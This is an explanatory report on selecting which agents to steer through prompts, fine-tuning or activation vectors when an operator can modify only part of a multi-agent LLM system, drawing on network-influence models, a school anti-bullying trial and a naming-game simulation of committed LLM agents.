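# Which agents to steer when only part of a multi-agent system can be modified

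## The problem of partial access and the terms it needs

A multi-agent system is a group of software agents that share a task or an environment and affect one another. In this report, each agent is a large language model with a role, a prompt and often tools, such as a database or a code editor. The agents exchange messages or watch one another's actions. Companies use these systems to answer questions and write software. Researchers also use them to simulate small societies whose members trade, argue or draw on a shared resource.

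The operator of a multi-agent system usually cares about the result for the whole group, and well-behaved agents do not guarantee a good group result. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. Each agent polled the system many times a second to get its own jobs through. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117.

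An operator who wants a better result from a multi-agent system can often change only some of its agents, and must decide which ones. Steering here means any deliberate change to how one agent behaves. The agents the operator chooses to steer form the target set. The rest are the unsteered agents, whether the operator chose not to change them or could not.

### Why access is partial

The simplest reason for partial access is that different parties own different agents. Eon, a cloud data company, runs an assistant called Buzz, which answers plain-language questions about a company's cloud inventory, customer records, support desk and call transcripts. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an August 2026 account by Eon's engineers, describes how Buzz was built. A root agent receives each question, picks a specialist and assembles the reply. About twenty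 specialists run in the same service as the root agent. Of those outside it, one holds production credentials and is released on another team's schedule, and another is released whenever the company's data model changes. Customers may also plug in agents they built themselves. Eon will never see the source code of these agents and can only call them.

So the degree of access varies even within one firm. Buzz reaches the outside agents through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that lets agents from different makers find one another and delegate work. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organizations support the standard and that it is in production use in supply chains and financial services. A2A deliberately lets agents cooperate without revealing their memory, logic or tools, which IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists as a benefit.

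An operator may also own an agent without having direct access to the model behind it. Users of a closed model send text and get text back, and the provider decides what else they may modify and for how long. For example, Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reported a round of retirements that removed customers' fine-tuned versions along with the base models.

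Testing a change to one agent is also expensive, because the whole system has to be run, and run repeatedly, since its outputs vary. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that a multi-agent system usually uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) as a single agent on an equivalent task.

A change can also break a system that works. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) put a supervising model over a team of question-answering agents and let it intervene when one agent handed work to another. Without training, the supervisor made the team worse. When the researchers forced it to intervene at every handoff, the average score fell by 7.14 points and the number of agent turns per task rose from 9.2 to 24.1. After reinforcement learning, the same kind of supervisor raised the score by 3.90 or 5.34 points, depending on how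 often it intervened. The harm came from unskilled intervention, but an operator seldom knows beforehand whether their own intervention will be skilled.

Sometimes one developer can modify every agent in a system. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers, all run by Anthropic, that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Because every agent in such a team can be modified, the choice of a target set depends on economy and caution rather than access.

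### Four ways to change an agent

The easiest way to modify an agent is to rewrite its prompt, the instructions it is given. This requires only permission to edit the prompt, and it works on closed models. Fine-tuning trains the model further, changing its weights, the stored numbers that determine its behavior. It requires either the weights themselves or a provider that sells fine-tuning as a service. An operator can also fine-tune a few agents in a team and freeze the others. Model replacement puts a different model in the same role, which requires control over which model the agent calls.

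Activation steering, the least familiar of the four methods, changes a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. It adds a fixed vector to those numbers while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken some trait. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) distinguishes the methods by what they change: fine-tuning changes the model, prompting changes its input, and activation steering changes its intermediate computation. The operator must therefore host the model or have equivalent access to its internals. With *vLLM Hook v1*, a plug-in for a widely used program that serves open models, the operator names the layers, the vector and the strength in a settings file. The operator can also override these settings for each request, so one copy of a model could serve both steered and unsteered agents.

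Does any of this change what an agent does, or only how it talks? Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, give the cleanest answer for activation steering. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, play the Dictator Game, in which a player with 100 units of money decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. One prompt called the player generous and another called it selfish, with every other word the same. The model gave away 49.1% on average under the first and 22.1% under the second. The researchers compared the activations in the two cases, picked out the internal features that differed consistently, and combined the differences into a vector f for each layer. Steering is then an addition:

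h′ = h + αf

Here h is the activation without steering, and α sets the strength and direction of the steering. A positive α pushes the activation toward the generous pattern, and a negative α pushes it toward the selfish one.

The vector also changed behavior in games that were not used to build it. In the Trust Game, an investor sends part of its money to a partner, who receives a multiple of it and may return some. The unsteered model invested 16.4% of its endowment, compared with 43.2% at α = 1 and 2.8% at α = −1. In the Public Goods Game, where players pay into a common pot that benefits everyone, contributions rose and fell in the same way. The answers to three arithmetic puzzles barely changed, so the vector was not simply inflating numbers.

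Steering can still affect a model's words and choices differently, so measuring it by tone can overestimate its effect on behavior. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built a similar vector for another small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, and raised its average gift in the Dictator Game from $15 to as much as $55. But in a game about making amends for a loss, strong steering tripled the altruism score that a judging model gave to the answers, while the amount offered rose by only half. With a forgiveness vector, the model sounded more forgiving after a betrayal in a Trust Game but acted less forgivingly.

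Activation steering has no general advantage over a good prompt either. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested steering on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for a prompt, but only 51.4 compared with 89.1 on impersonating public figures, which requires knowledge. As steering strength increased, relevance and coherence fell, and beyond a certain point the trait also weakened. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) found that steering Llama-3.3-70B often worked better than a basic persona prompt, but its advantage was smaller over prompts with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. A newer technique in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares well with prompting on persona tests but does worse on complex instructions.

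*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that activation steering almost surely puts a model into internal states that no prompt can produce. Experiments that steer an open model with vectors therefore show what is possible with access to the internals, but the owner of a closed model cannot use them to predict what a rewritten prompt will achieve. The experiments cited here also all steered a model on its own, with no other agents responding to it.

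### The problem stated

Let a system have N agents, and let M be the ones the operator can modify. For a target set T, write yᵢ(T) for the outcome of agent i once the operator has steered the agents in T, averaged over repeated runs. The outcome might be the share of its money that an agent contributes, or simply 1 if it follows some desired convention and 0 if it does not. The problem is to choose k agents from M so as to maximize the population's mean outcome:

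Y(T) = (1/N) × [y₁(T) + y₂(T) + … + y_N(T)]

The sum runs over all N agents, including those outside M.

Because agents interact, the value of steering one depends on which others are steered. Two agents that talk to the same neighbours, for example, may largely duplicate each other. The operator therefore can't just measure how much each agent improves when steered and take the k best, but in principle has to compare whole sets. There are 45 ways to pick two agents out of ten and 2,118,760 ways to pick five out of fifty, and each set would need several runs to evaluate. This makes shortcuts appealing. One is attribution, an estimate of how much the system's outcome changes when the operator changes a single agent. Another is the agent's position in the network.

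### Position in a network

A link is a channel through which one agent sees another's messages or actions. For example, a system might have eight agents, A to H. A, B, C and D all exchange messages with one another. D also exchanges messages with E, E with F, and F with both G and H. These links form a cluster of four agents with a tail that forks at the end.

Centrality is the general name for any score of how important a position is. Three scores recur in this literature.

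| Agent | Degree | Eigenvector centrality (D = 1) | Betweenness centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (each) | 3 | 0.91 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 1.00 | 12 |
| E | 2 | 0.37 | 12 |
| F | 3 | 0.15 | 11 |
| G, H (each) | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

An agent's degree is the number of links it has, and an agent with a very high degree is called a hub. D is the closest to a hub here, but the root agent in Buzz is a much clearer example.

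Eigenvector centrality gives an agent more credit for links to well-linked agents. Each agent's score is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores. It can be computed by giving every agent a score of 1, then repeatedly replacing each score with the sum of the neighbours' scores and rescaling, until the scores stop changing. A and F have three links each, but A scores six times as high because its links lead into the cluster, while F's lead to E and to two agents with no other links.

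Betweenness centrality counts the pairs of other agents whose shortest connecting path runs through a given agent. If a pair has several shortest paths, the agent is credited with the fraction that run through it. E has only two links, but every message from the cluster to F, G or H must pass through it, so its betweenness is 4 × 3 = 12. A has more links than E but a betweenness of zero, because its neighbours are all linked directly to one another.

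An operator who can steer two agents would pick D first under any of these scores. The second pick would be E by betweenness, one of A, B and C by eigenvector centrality, and any of A, B, C and F by degree. The choice is harder still in real systems, because many of their links run one way. A specialist may read only the router's request, and its influence then depends on how many agents read its output.

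### Where a change in the average comes from

Suppose the operator has steered k agents and the population's mean has moved. The movement has two parts:

mean change = (k/N) × direct effect + ((N − k)/N) × spillover

The direct effect is the average change in the steered agents themselves, measured inside the system. Spillover is the average change in the unsteered agents that results from steering the others, and it can be positive or negative. The equation is bookkeeping, true of any average, and it predicts nothing. But it does show how much has to come from where. Four invented cases with N = 10 and k = 2:

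| Case | Direct effect | Spillover | Mean change, all ten agents | Mean change, eight unsteered agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence on others | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Others follow a little | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Steered agents pulled back | 0.3 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Others compensate | 0.5 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.125 |

In the second row, a spillover of 0.1, a fifth of the direct effect, nearly doubles the total because it applies to eight agents and the direct effect applies to only two. Spillover matters more when the target set is a smaller share of the population. With two steered agents in a hundred, the direct effect of 0.5 adds 0.01 to the mean, and the same spillover adds 0.098.

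The third row shows dilution, the loss of a steered agent's effect because the unsteered agents outweigh it or pull it back. In this row they pull it back, as an agent that would give generously on its own drifts toward the habits of its stingier partners. An example of outweighing is a majority vote among ten agents, where two can permanently change their votes without changing the decision. The last row shows an offsetting response, in which unsteered agents contribute less because the steered ones contribute more. The others may free-ride because the common pot is fuller, and in this example a one-eighth drop in each of their contributions is enough to cancel the gain.

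The effect of steering an agent depends heavily on susceptibility, which is how far an agent moves when a peer disagrees with it. Spillover is larger when the steered agent's neighbors are susceptible, but if the steered agent is also susceptible, its peers may persuade it to drop its new behavior. Theoretical models often rule this out by assuming committed agents, which never change their position. Critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns an established convention. Where such a threshold exists, spillover depends on how many agents are steered. Suppose the critical mass is 30% in a group of ten. Two committed agents change no one else, so the new convention stays at 20%, but adding a third brings over the other seven. An operator who tried only one agent and then two would wrongly conclude that steering does not spread.

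The last two columns of the table differ in whether the average includes the steered agents, and published results differ in the same way. In the first row, the population average improves by 0.10 although no agent has influenced another. This is a real gain for an operator who cares about the total, but it is not evidence that behavior spreads. If a study reports only the overall mean, readers cannot separate the direct effect of steering from its spread to other agents.

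### An older question about people

Public health researchers faced the same choice long before language models existed. They could train a few members of a community and hoped that the rest would follow. Choosing the first people, or agents, to receive a behavior that is meant to spread is known as seeding. Valente (2012), in *Network Interventions*, sorted the options into four kinds:

- Individuals: recruit particular people for their position in the network. In most of the studies he reviewed, these were the 10 to 15% whom their peers named most often as leaders.
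- Segmentation: change a whole group at the same time, as when an office adopts a new workflow that is useless unless everyone uses it.
- Induction: stimulate contact along the links that already exist, for example through word-of-mouth campaigns or by having recruits bring in their friends.
- Alteration: change the network itself, by adding or removing people or links.

Most proposals for steering language-model agents derive from one of Valente's four kinds of intervention. Steering the best-connected agents is the first kind, steering neighbors together resembles the second, and changing links belongs to the fourth. Measuring each agent's effect beforehand has no real counterpart among the four, because researchers can't rerun a human community with one person replaced. Valente did not rank the four kinds. He thought the right choice depended on the data, the behavior and the setting,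 and noted that researchers had tested few of the alternatives.

Valente's advice also assumes that a human seed must first be persuaded, which is mostly not a problem with agents. He describes each person as having a threshold, the share of their contacts who must adopt a practice before they will. Leaders can be hard to persuade because they have a stake in the status quo. In a 1960s study he cites, opinion leaders among public health officials adopted measles immunization early because it suited their profession, but were late to adopt diabetes screening, which looked riskier. For controversial changes, he therefore suggests recruiting people who bridge separate groups, since they may be more open to change than leaders are.

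An operator can steer an agent without persuading it. The new prompt or vector takes effect whether or not any neighbour has adopted the behavior, so the agent's own resistance matters less, though it does not disappear. When Sun and Zhang steered their model strongly toward selfishness, it began to offer more money again. The unsteered agents still have to be persuaded by what they read, much as people do. But one of Valente's reasons for passing over the leader is that the leader will refuse, and this reason is much weaker when the leader is a language model whose prompt the operator can edit.

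## The case for steering the best-connected agents

More agents read a hub's messages than any other agent's, and those agents pass on what they pick up. So the obvious plan is to steer the hub first, then the next best-connected agent, and so on until no more agents can be modified. The theory behind this plan is precise enough to show when it works and when the hub has no advantage.

### Choosing seeds for a cascade

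The standard form of the problem comes from viral marketing. A company can give free samples to k people and must choose the k who will lead to the most adoption through word of mouth. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) studies two simple models of how adoption spreads, both of which treat adoption as permanent. In the independent cascade model, each new adopter gets one chance to convert each neighbour and succeeds with a fixed probability. In the linear threshold model, each person has a random threshold between 0 and 1 and adopts once the weighted share of their neighbours who have adopted reaches it.

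Write σ(T) for the expected number of adopters at the end if the company seeds the set T. Finding the set of k seeds with the largest σ is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on every large network. But σ has diminishing returns. Adding a person v to a small set S gains at least as much as adding v to a larger set R that contains S:

σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(R ∪ {v}) − σ(R)

The proof for the cascade model starts by flipping all the coins in advance, one for each possible conversion, and keeping only the links on which the conversion would succeed. The final adopters are the people the seeds can reach along the surviving links. A new seed adds only the people the existing seeds don't already reach, and the more seeds there are, the fewer such people remain. This is true however the coins land, so it is also true on average.

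Diminishing returns limit how far a simple greedy algorithm can fall short of the best possible result. The algorithm picks the person with the largest σ, then repeatedly adds the person who increases the total most, until it has k people. Suppose the best set of k people reaches a total of OPT. At any step, adding all k members of that set would close the remaining gap to OPT, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it alone, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/k)^k of OPT, which never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%. The greedy algorithm thus reaches at least 63% of OPT, and at least 75% when k = 2.

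Kempe and colleagues compared greedy selection with seeding the best-connected people in a network of 10,748 physicists linked by co-authorship. Under the linear threshold model, seeding the physicists with the most links worked far better than seeding at random, but greedy selection reached about 18% more people. Many of the best-connected physicists were clustered together and reached the same colleagues.

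The same problem appears in the earlier network of eight agents, where A, B, C and D form a cluster and a tail runs from D through E and F to G and H. If each steered agent converts only its direct neighbours, steering D converts A, B, C and E. Adding A, which scores just below D on eigenvector centrality, then gains nothing. Adding F instead, which has the same degree as A, brings in F, G and H and completes the set. D is the right first choice, but the second choice should depend on which agents D has already converted.

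Hubs can be highly redundant as seeds. When Kempe and colleagues gave each contact a 10% chance of success, a well-chosen first seed reached almost a quarter of the network, and further hubs added almost nothing to that reach. Beyond 12 seeds, choosing agents at random worked better than choosing those with the most connections.

The 63% guarantee also fails for overturning a convention, where it would be most useful. It relies on averaging over random thresholds. If every agent adopts at the same fixed threshold, such as half of its neighbours, Kempe and colleagues showed that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum, assuming that P is not equal to NP, as most computer scientists believe. Below a critical mass, committed agents change nobody else, so an operator who adds agents greedily would see no gain from any first choice and would have no basis for choosing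 the second.

Greedy selection also takes a lot of computation. Kempe and colleagues estimated σ for each candidate set from 10,000 simulated runs. Each of their runs was a series of coin flips, but running a team of language models that many times for every candidate set would be impractical. Ranking agents by degree requires only a map of the links between them.

### Agents that average their neighbours

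Many of the behaviours an operator wants to change vary by degree, such as the share of its money that an agent gives away. The DeGroot model represents such a behaviour with a number for each agent. In every round, each agent replaces its number with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) credits the version with equal weights to French, who wanted to measure an agent's social power, meaning its ability to influence the opinion the group finally agrees on.

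Take a star of five agents: a hub linked to four leaves, which have no links to one another. The hub averages five numbers, so each counts for 1/5. A leaf averages two, its own and the hub's, so each counts for 1/2. To find each agent's social power, look for a weighted sum of the five opinions that a round of averaging leaves unchanged. Let the hub's weight be p and each leaf's weight q. After one round, the hub's old opinion survives in the hub's new one (a fifth of it) and in the four leaves' new ones (half of each). For the sum to stay the same,

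p = p/5 + 4 × q/2, and p + 4q = 1

which gives p = 5/13 and q = 2/13. Once everyone agrees, the weighted sum is simply the shared opinion, so these weights are each agent's share in the final consensus. If the hub starts at 1 and the rest at 0, the group settles at 0.38. If a leaf starts at 1 instead, it settles at 0.15. With equal averaging over two-way links, an agent's weight is always proportional to its degree plus one, so degree is exactly the right score.

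This calculation assumes a single push, after which the steered agent averages like every other agent. But most steering persists. If the steered agent is committed, meaning that it stays at 1 permanently, then every other agent in a connected network also ends at 1, wherever the committed agent sits. The proof tracks each agent's distance from 1. The committed agent's distance is always zero, and every other agent's new distance is an average of old ones, so the largest distance can never grow. Once the committed agent's influence has reached every agent, all distances are strictly smaller than the old maximum. Repeating the argument shows that the distances shrink to zero.

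Position then affects only speed, but by a large margin. With a committed hub in the star, the leaves are at 0.97 after five rounds. With a committed leaf, the other four agents average 0.33 after five rounds and take 36 rounds to pass 0.95. A team that exchanges only a handful of messages before answering will not reach round 36.

It is hard to believe that one stubborn agent could eventually convert a population of thousands. The Friedkin-Johnsen model avoids this conclusion by giving each agent an anchor, a fixed prior opinion to which it keeps returning. With anchor weight a and prior sᵢ, agent i's next opinion is

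xᵢ(next) = a × sᵢ + (1 − a) × (average of its neighbours' opinions)

A fuller version also gives some weight to the agent's own previous opinion. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* that this version closely matches how teams of language models revise their answers.

Return to the star, with every prior at 0, an anchor weight of 0.2 and one agent fixed at 1. If that agent is the hub, each leaf settles at 0.8 × 1 = 0.80. If it is a leaf, the hub settles at h = 0.8 × (1 + 3l)/4, where l is the opinion of each remaining leaf and equals 0.8h. Solving gives h ≈ 0.38 and l ≈ 0.31, so the four unsteered agents average about 0.33. Other anchor weights give the following results:

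| Anchor weight | Unsteered average, hub fixed at 1 | Unsteered average, leaf fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

When the other agents hold more firmly to their priors, steering any agent has less effect, but the hub's relative advantage over a leaf grows. A leaf's influence reaches the other leaves only through the hub, and it weakens at each step because each agent it reaches partly holds to its prior.

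Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas (2013) proved in *Opinion maximization in social networks* that fixing agents' opinions at 1 in a Friedkin-Johnsen model has diminishing returns, so the greedy guarantee applies here too. The greedy algorithm tended to pick high-degree agents first, particularly those with low priors. On small networks, including a karate club and a group of dolphins, picking agents by degree alone did nearly as well. Picking agents by lowest prior alone was the worst or nearly the worst method when few agents were targeted.

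Steering the hub can lose its advantage if the operator changes an agent's prior instead of fixing its expressed opinion, and the agent goes on listening to its neighbours. In the same paper, Gionis and colleagues showed that on a network with two-way links, the sum of the expressed opinions then equals the sum of the priors. Changing one agent's prior from 0 to 1 therefore has the same effect on the average whichever agent the operator picks, regardless of the network's structure.

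In their version, each additional neighbour reduces the weight on an agent's own prior, so the hub of the star has an anchor weight of 1/5 and a leaf has one of 1/2. Raising the hub's prior to 1 brings the hub to only 0.33 and each leaf to 0.17. Raising one leaf's prior to 1 instead brings that leaf to 0.58, the hub to 0.17 and the other leaves to 0.08. The population average is 0.20 either way, but steering the hub changes the other agents more and the steered agent less.

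A steered language model seems closer to an agent with a changed prior than to one with a fixed opinion, because a new prompt or activation vector usually shifts what the agent is inclined to do, and the agent still reads its neighbours' messages. If every agent has an anchor weight of 0.2, regardless of how many neighbours it has, the hub's advantage returns. Raising the hub's prior then lifts the population average to 0.47, compared with 0.13 for a leaf. So the case for steering the hub requires that having more neighbours does not make it proportionally easier to sway. An operator could try to ensure this by also steering how firmly the hub holds its opinion. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey, describes work on the related problem of modifying agents' susceptibilities to raise the total of their opinions.

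All of these calculations assume the priors and weights are known. Theologis, Terzi and Pitoura (2026), in *Robust Opinion Maximization*, call that assumption unrealistic and choose the intervention with the best worst-case result when the priors are uncertain. Their method handles networks of a million agents in minutes. Operators of far smaller teams would benefit from the same caution, since they rarely know the priors of agents that belong to somebody else.

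### When efforts reinforce or replace one another

In the averaging models, agents imitate one another. But agents may also respond to a neighbour's effort by doing less themselves, and in that case the advice about hubs can reverse. Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2019), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, cover both possibilities with one equation. Agent i chooses an effort

aᵢ = bᵢ + β × (sum of its neighbours' efforts)

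where bᵢ is the effort it would make on its own. If β is positive, efforts are complements: each agent works harder when its neighbours do, like firms that collaborate on research. If β is negative, efforts are substitutes, as when an agent stops gathering information that its neighbours will share anyway. A planner can change the b's, at a cost equal to the square of each change, and wants to maximize the total welfare of the group.

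The solution breaks any intervention into principal components, which are the eigenvectors of the matrix of links. Each is a pattern of pushes that the network scales up or down without changing its shape. The component with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by 1/(1 − βλ). When efforts are complements, the component with the largest λ grows most, and its entries are the agents' eigenvector centralities. A planner with a large budget should therefore push each agent almost exactly in proportion to its eigenvector centrality. When efforts are substitutes, the component with the smallest λ grows most, so a planner with a large budget should push agents in proportion to that component's entries instead.

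For example, in a ring of four agents, each linked to the two beside it, the first component pushes all four equally (λ = 2), and the last pushes neighboring agents in opposite directions (λ = −2).

| Change in what the four agents would do alone | Change in effort, β = 0.25 | Change in effort, β = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | +2 each | +0.67 each |
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | +0.67, −0.67, +0.67, −0.67 | +2, −2, +2, −2 |

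When agents' efforts are substitutes, pushing every agent to do more is partly self-defeating, because each agent does less when it sees its neighbours doing more. If one agent is pushed to do more and its neighbour to do less, the neighbour's reduced effort gives the first agent a further reason to do more, which gives the neighbour a further reason to do less.

Targeting the last component need not raise average effort, though. In Galeotti and colleagues' main examples, welfare depends on the sum of squared efforts, so changing four agents' efforts by +2, −2, +2 and −2 counts as a large change even though mean effort stays the same. The large-budget result also does not extend to their example of a local public good, such as shared information. In that example, a planner with a large enough budget would give everyone what they need, and nobody would have to make any effort.

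An operator who cares about the mean can still use the equation. In the five-agent star with β = 0.25, raising one agent's b by 1 raises total effort by 2.67 if that agent is the hub and by 1.67 if it is a leaf. With β = −0.25, the hub becomes the worst agent to steer. Steering a leaf raises the total by 1, but steering the hub leaves it unchanged, because the hub does 1.33 more and each of the four leaves does 0.33 less. So before steering a hub to contribute more to a common pot, an operator should find out whether the other agents match contributions or free-ride on them.

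### A trial in 56 schools

*Changing climates of conflict* (Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, 2016) reports a large field test of well-connected seeds in New Jersey middle schools in 2012 and 2013. The researchers wanted to know whether students could reduce bullying and other conflict by changing what their peers saw as normal. According to CNN's *The key to stop bullying* (2016), they asked 24,191 students in 56 schools to name up to ten schoolmates they had chosen to spend time with in recent weeks. The 10% named most often were the "social referents".

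A random half of the schools ran the program. Princeton University's *Students with influence over peers reduce school bullying by 30 percent* (2016) reports that the researchers invited 22 to 30 students at each of these schools to act as seeds. The seeds met a trainer every other week, made posters and slogans about the conflicts they saw at their school, and gave orange wristbands to students who had behaved well. The researchers chose the seeds at random, so the number of referents among them varied by chance.

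The effect was stronger in schools where more of the seeds were referents. Students with ties to a referent seed were also more likely to report that a friend had talked to them about reducing conflict, and that their schoolmates disapproved of conflict. Aronow, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data*, explain that randomizing both schools and students lets researchers measure this kind of spillover, meaning effects on students who did not take part, provided that the map of friendships is accurate. If the program also reached friends of friends, an analysis that counts only direct ties could be biased.

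The overall result is weaker than its publicity suggested. The original paper reported a 30% fall in disciplinary reports of conflict. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2018), in *Correction*, lowered this to 25% after finding that the first figure came partly from rounding. They also noted that the overall effect on these reports was not statistically significant at the 5% level. On average, students in the program schools did not see conflict as less normal than students elsewhere did. According to CNN, Paluck suggested that a visible campaign against conflict may have led some students to think conflict was common. The evidence for referents therefore looks better than the evidence for the program as a whole.

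Another difficulty in applying this to language models is that referents differed from other students in more than their number of ties. According to Princeton University's account, many had an older sibling, were dating, and received compliments on their family's house. Their peers may have copied them because they seemed grown-up or well-off, and the same qualities may have brought them their friends. An agent in a software system gets its links from the system's design and has no such qualities. Unlike a trial on people, a simulation can separate the effect of a well-connected position from the effect of the holder's personal qualities.

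### Critical mass at the hubs

Passaro, Flint and colleagues ran such a simulation in October 2026 (*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, 2026). Their agents play the naming game, in which two linked agents each produce one of two words and succeed if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, and none has an incentive to bring about agreement across the whole population.

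Simulating 10,000 live language models over thousands of rounds would cost far too much, so the researchers used policies that Flint and colleagues had already extracted from four models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. A policy is a table that gives the probability that the model produces each word, for every possible state of an agent's memory. Flint and colleagues built the tables by describing each memory state to the model in a prompt and recording its output probabilities. They found that the tables closely reproduced simulations with the models themselves. All the agents in a population follow the same policy, so a hub differs from the other agents only in its links and the interactions it has through them.

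The study used two kinds of network, and in both every agent had at least four links. In the more uneven kind, agents averaged 8.64 links and a few had as many as 100. In the more even kind, they averaged 4.76, and 83.6% had four or five. Each run began with all agents agreed on one word. The researchers then added committed agents that always produced the other word, placing them at the best-connected positions, at the least-connected positions or at random. They defined critical mass as the smallest committed share at which the population switched words in at least half of the runs. Four models, eleven word pairs and two directions of change gave 88 critical-mass values for each placement.

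| Placement of committed agents | Uneven network, median | Uneven network, mean | More even network, median | More even network, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 9.0% | 6.4% | 14.5% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 21.1% | 12.8% | 19.0% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 36.6% | 15.4% | 21.3% |

A committed minority made up of hubs never had to be larger than one chosen at random, and a random one never had to be larger than one made up of the least-connected agents. On the uneven network, the median minority needed was about 260 agents when they were hubs and 1,600 when they were random. The median alone is a poor guide, however, because the mean for hubs was more than three times as high, so some conventions took a far larger minority to overturn than the typical one did. Where links were spread more evenly, the advantage of hubs over random agents was only twofold.

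The degrees that Passaro and colleagues report suggest that, at the median, the population tips when committed agents hold a certain share of link ends, and so of the places in its conversations. Hubs reach that share with fewer agents. On the uneven network, the agents with 36 or more links make up 2.5% of the population and average about 55 links each, so they hold about 16% of all link ends. A random 16% of agents holds about the same share, as do the least-connected 35%, who have barely more than four links each. The more even network fits the same pattern, with the least-connected 15.4% holding 12.9% of link ends and a random threshold of 12.8%.

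Another result in the paper supports this reading. The researchers measured how quickly hubs and other agents came to coordinate as a convention was first forming, then repeated the test with all the links reshuffled before every interaction. Reshuffling keeps each agent's number of links the same but removes its lasting relationships. By the time agents matched in 80% of their interactions, the hubs' lead was nearly the same in both versions, so they were ahead because they interacted more often.

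The simulation chooses a link at random and has the agents at both ends interact, so an agent with 55 links takes part in nearly fourteen times as many interactions as an agent with four. Some real hubs also interact more often than other agents, such as a router that handles every request. Others have many potential readers but seldom post anything, and for them the number of links will overstate influence. If each steered agent costs the same, as when a person must rewrite and test every prompt, steering hubs buys more influence for the same money. If the cost rises with the number of messages a steered agent sends, most of that advantage disappears.

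The study also has narrower limits. It gives agents only two words to choose from and a memory of five interactions. Unlike a live model, a policy table cannot respond to an argument or detect that a partner never changes its mind. All four models are well behind the current frontier, and Llama behaved differently from the others in several tests. Most importantly, the committed agents never change their choice, whereas a steered agent that still responds to its neighbours may be won back, and a hub has the most neighbours who could do this. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that position matters for agents that hold firm, but weaker evidence about agents that have only been given a new inclination.

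Hubs are also the agents most worth protecting. A faulty prompt edit or an unannounced model replacement spreads further from a hub than from any other agent, for the same reason that steering a hub is effective. Passaro and colleagues conclude that assessing the safety of a multi-agent system requires a map of which agents interact with each other as well as tests of the agents themselves. An operator can use that map to find the hubs and apply the strictest controls to them, such as limiting who may edit a hub's prompt, fixing its model version, and rerunning the whole system's tests after any change to it. In Eon's assistant Buzz, these controls would start with the root agent.

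## The case for steering more agents without a map

An operator who wants to steer hubs needs a map of who interacts with whom, and such maps are expensive for human populations. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018) cite an estimate that surveying the networks of 120 Indian villages would cost about $190,000 and take over eight months. They ask how many extra people a planner who ignores the network must seed to do as well as one who knows it perfectly. If only two or three more are needed, the planner should seed them and skip the survey.

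### Why a few extra seeds can be enough

Their main model is again the independent cascade, with c as the chance that news passes along a link. In a star with 1,000 leaves and c = 0.5, seeding the hub informs about 500 leaves. A single random seed is almost certainly a leaf, which informs the hub only half the time, so the expected reach falls to about 250. But with six random leaves, the chance that none informs the hub is only 1 in 64, so their expected reach is more than 98% of the hub's. The hub has so many neighbours that random seeding is bound to pick some of them, and any one of them can pass the news to the hub.

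For less regular networks, we can again flip all the coins in advance. The surviving links divide the population into separate clusters, and a seed informs everyone in its own cluster. If people have d links on average, an informed person passes the news to about cd neighbours. In a large network with links placed at random, if cd is above 1, one giant cluster holds a fixed share of the population and all the other clusters are tiny. Otherwise, every cluster is tiny.

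An omniscient planner, who knows in advance which conversations will succeed, puts one seed in the giant cluster and gains very little from the rest. Random seeding can reach the same cluster if just one seed lands in it. With cd = 1.5, the giant cluster holds about 58% of the population, so one random seed lands in it 58% of the time, and at least one of three does so 93% of the time. In simulations with 1,000 people at this value of cd, Akbarpour and colleagues found that seven random seeds reached at least 95% as many people as five chosen by the omniscient planner. No real planner could do better than the omniscient one.

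When cd is below 1, random seeding may do much worse than the optimum, but even the omniscient planner then reaches only a vanishing share of a large network. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) state that either a few more random seeds beat the best possible placement, or even that placement doesn't spread far.

Hubs do not justify mapping the network, at least in this model. On networks with enough very well-connected people, the result holds however small c is, because the hubs hear the news from their neighbours. As Kempe and colleagues also found, seeding central people can even do worse than seeding at random. In a sample of nearly 4,000 Facebook users, with a 5% chance of passing the news along each link, ten random seeds reached more people than eleven central ones.

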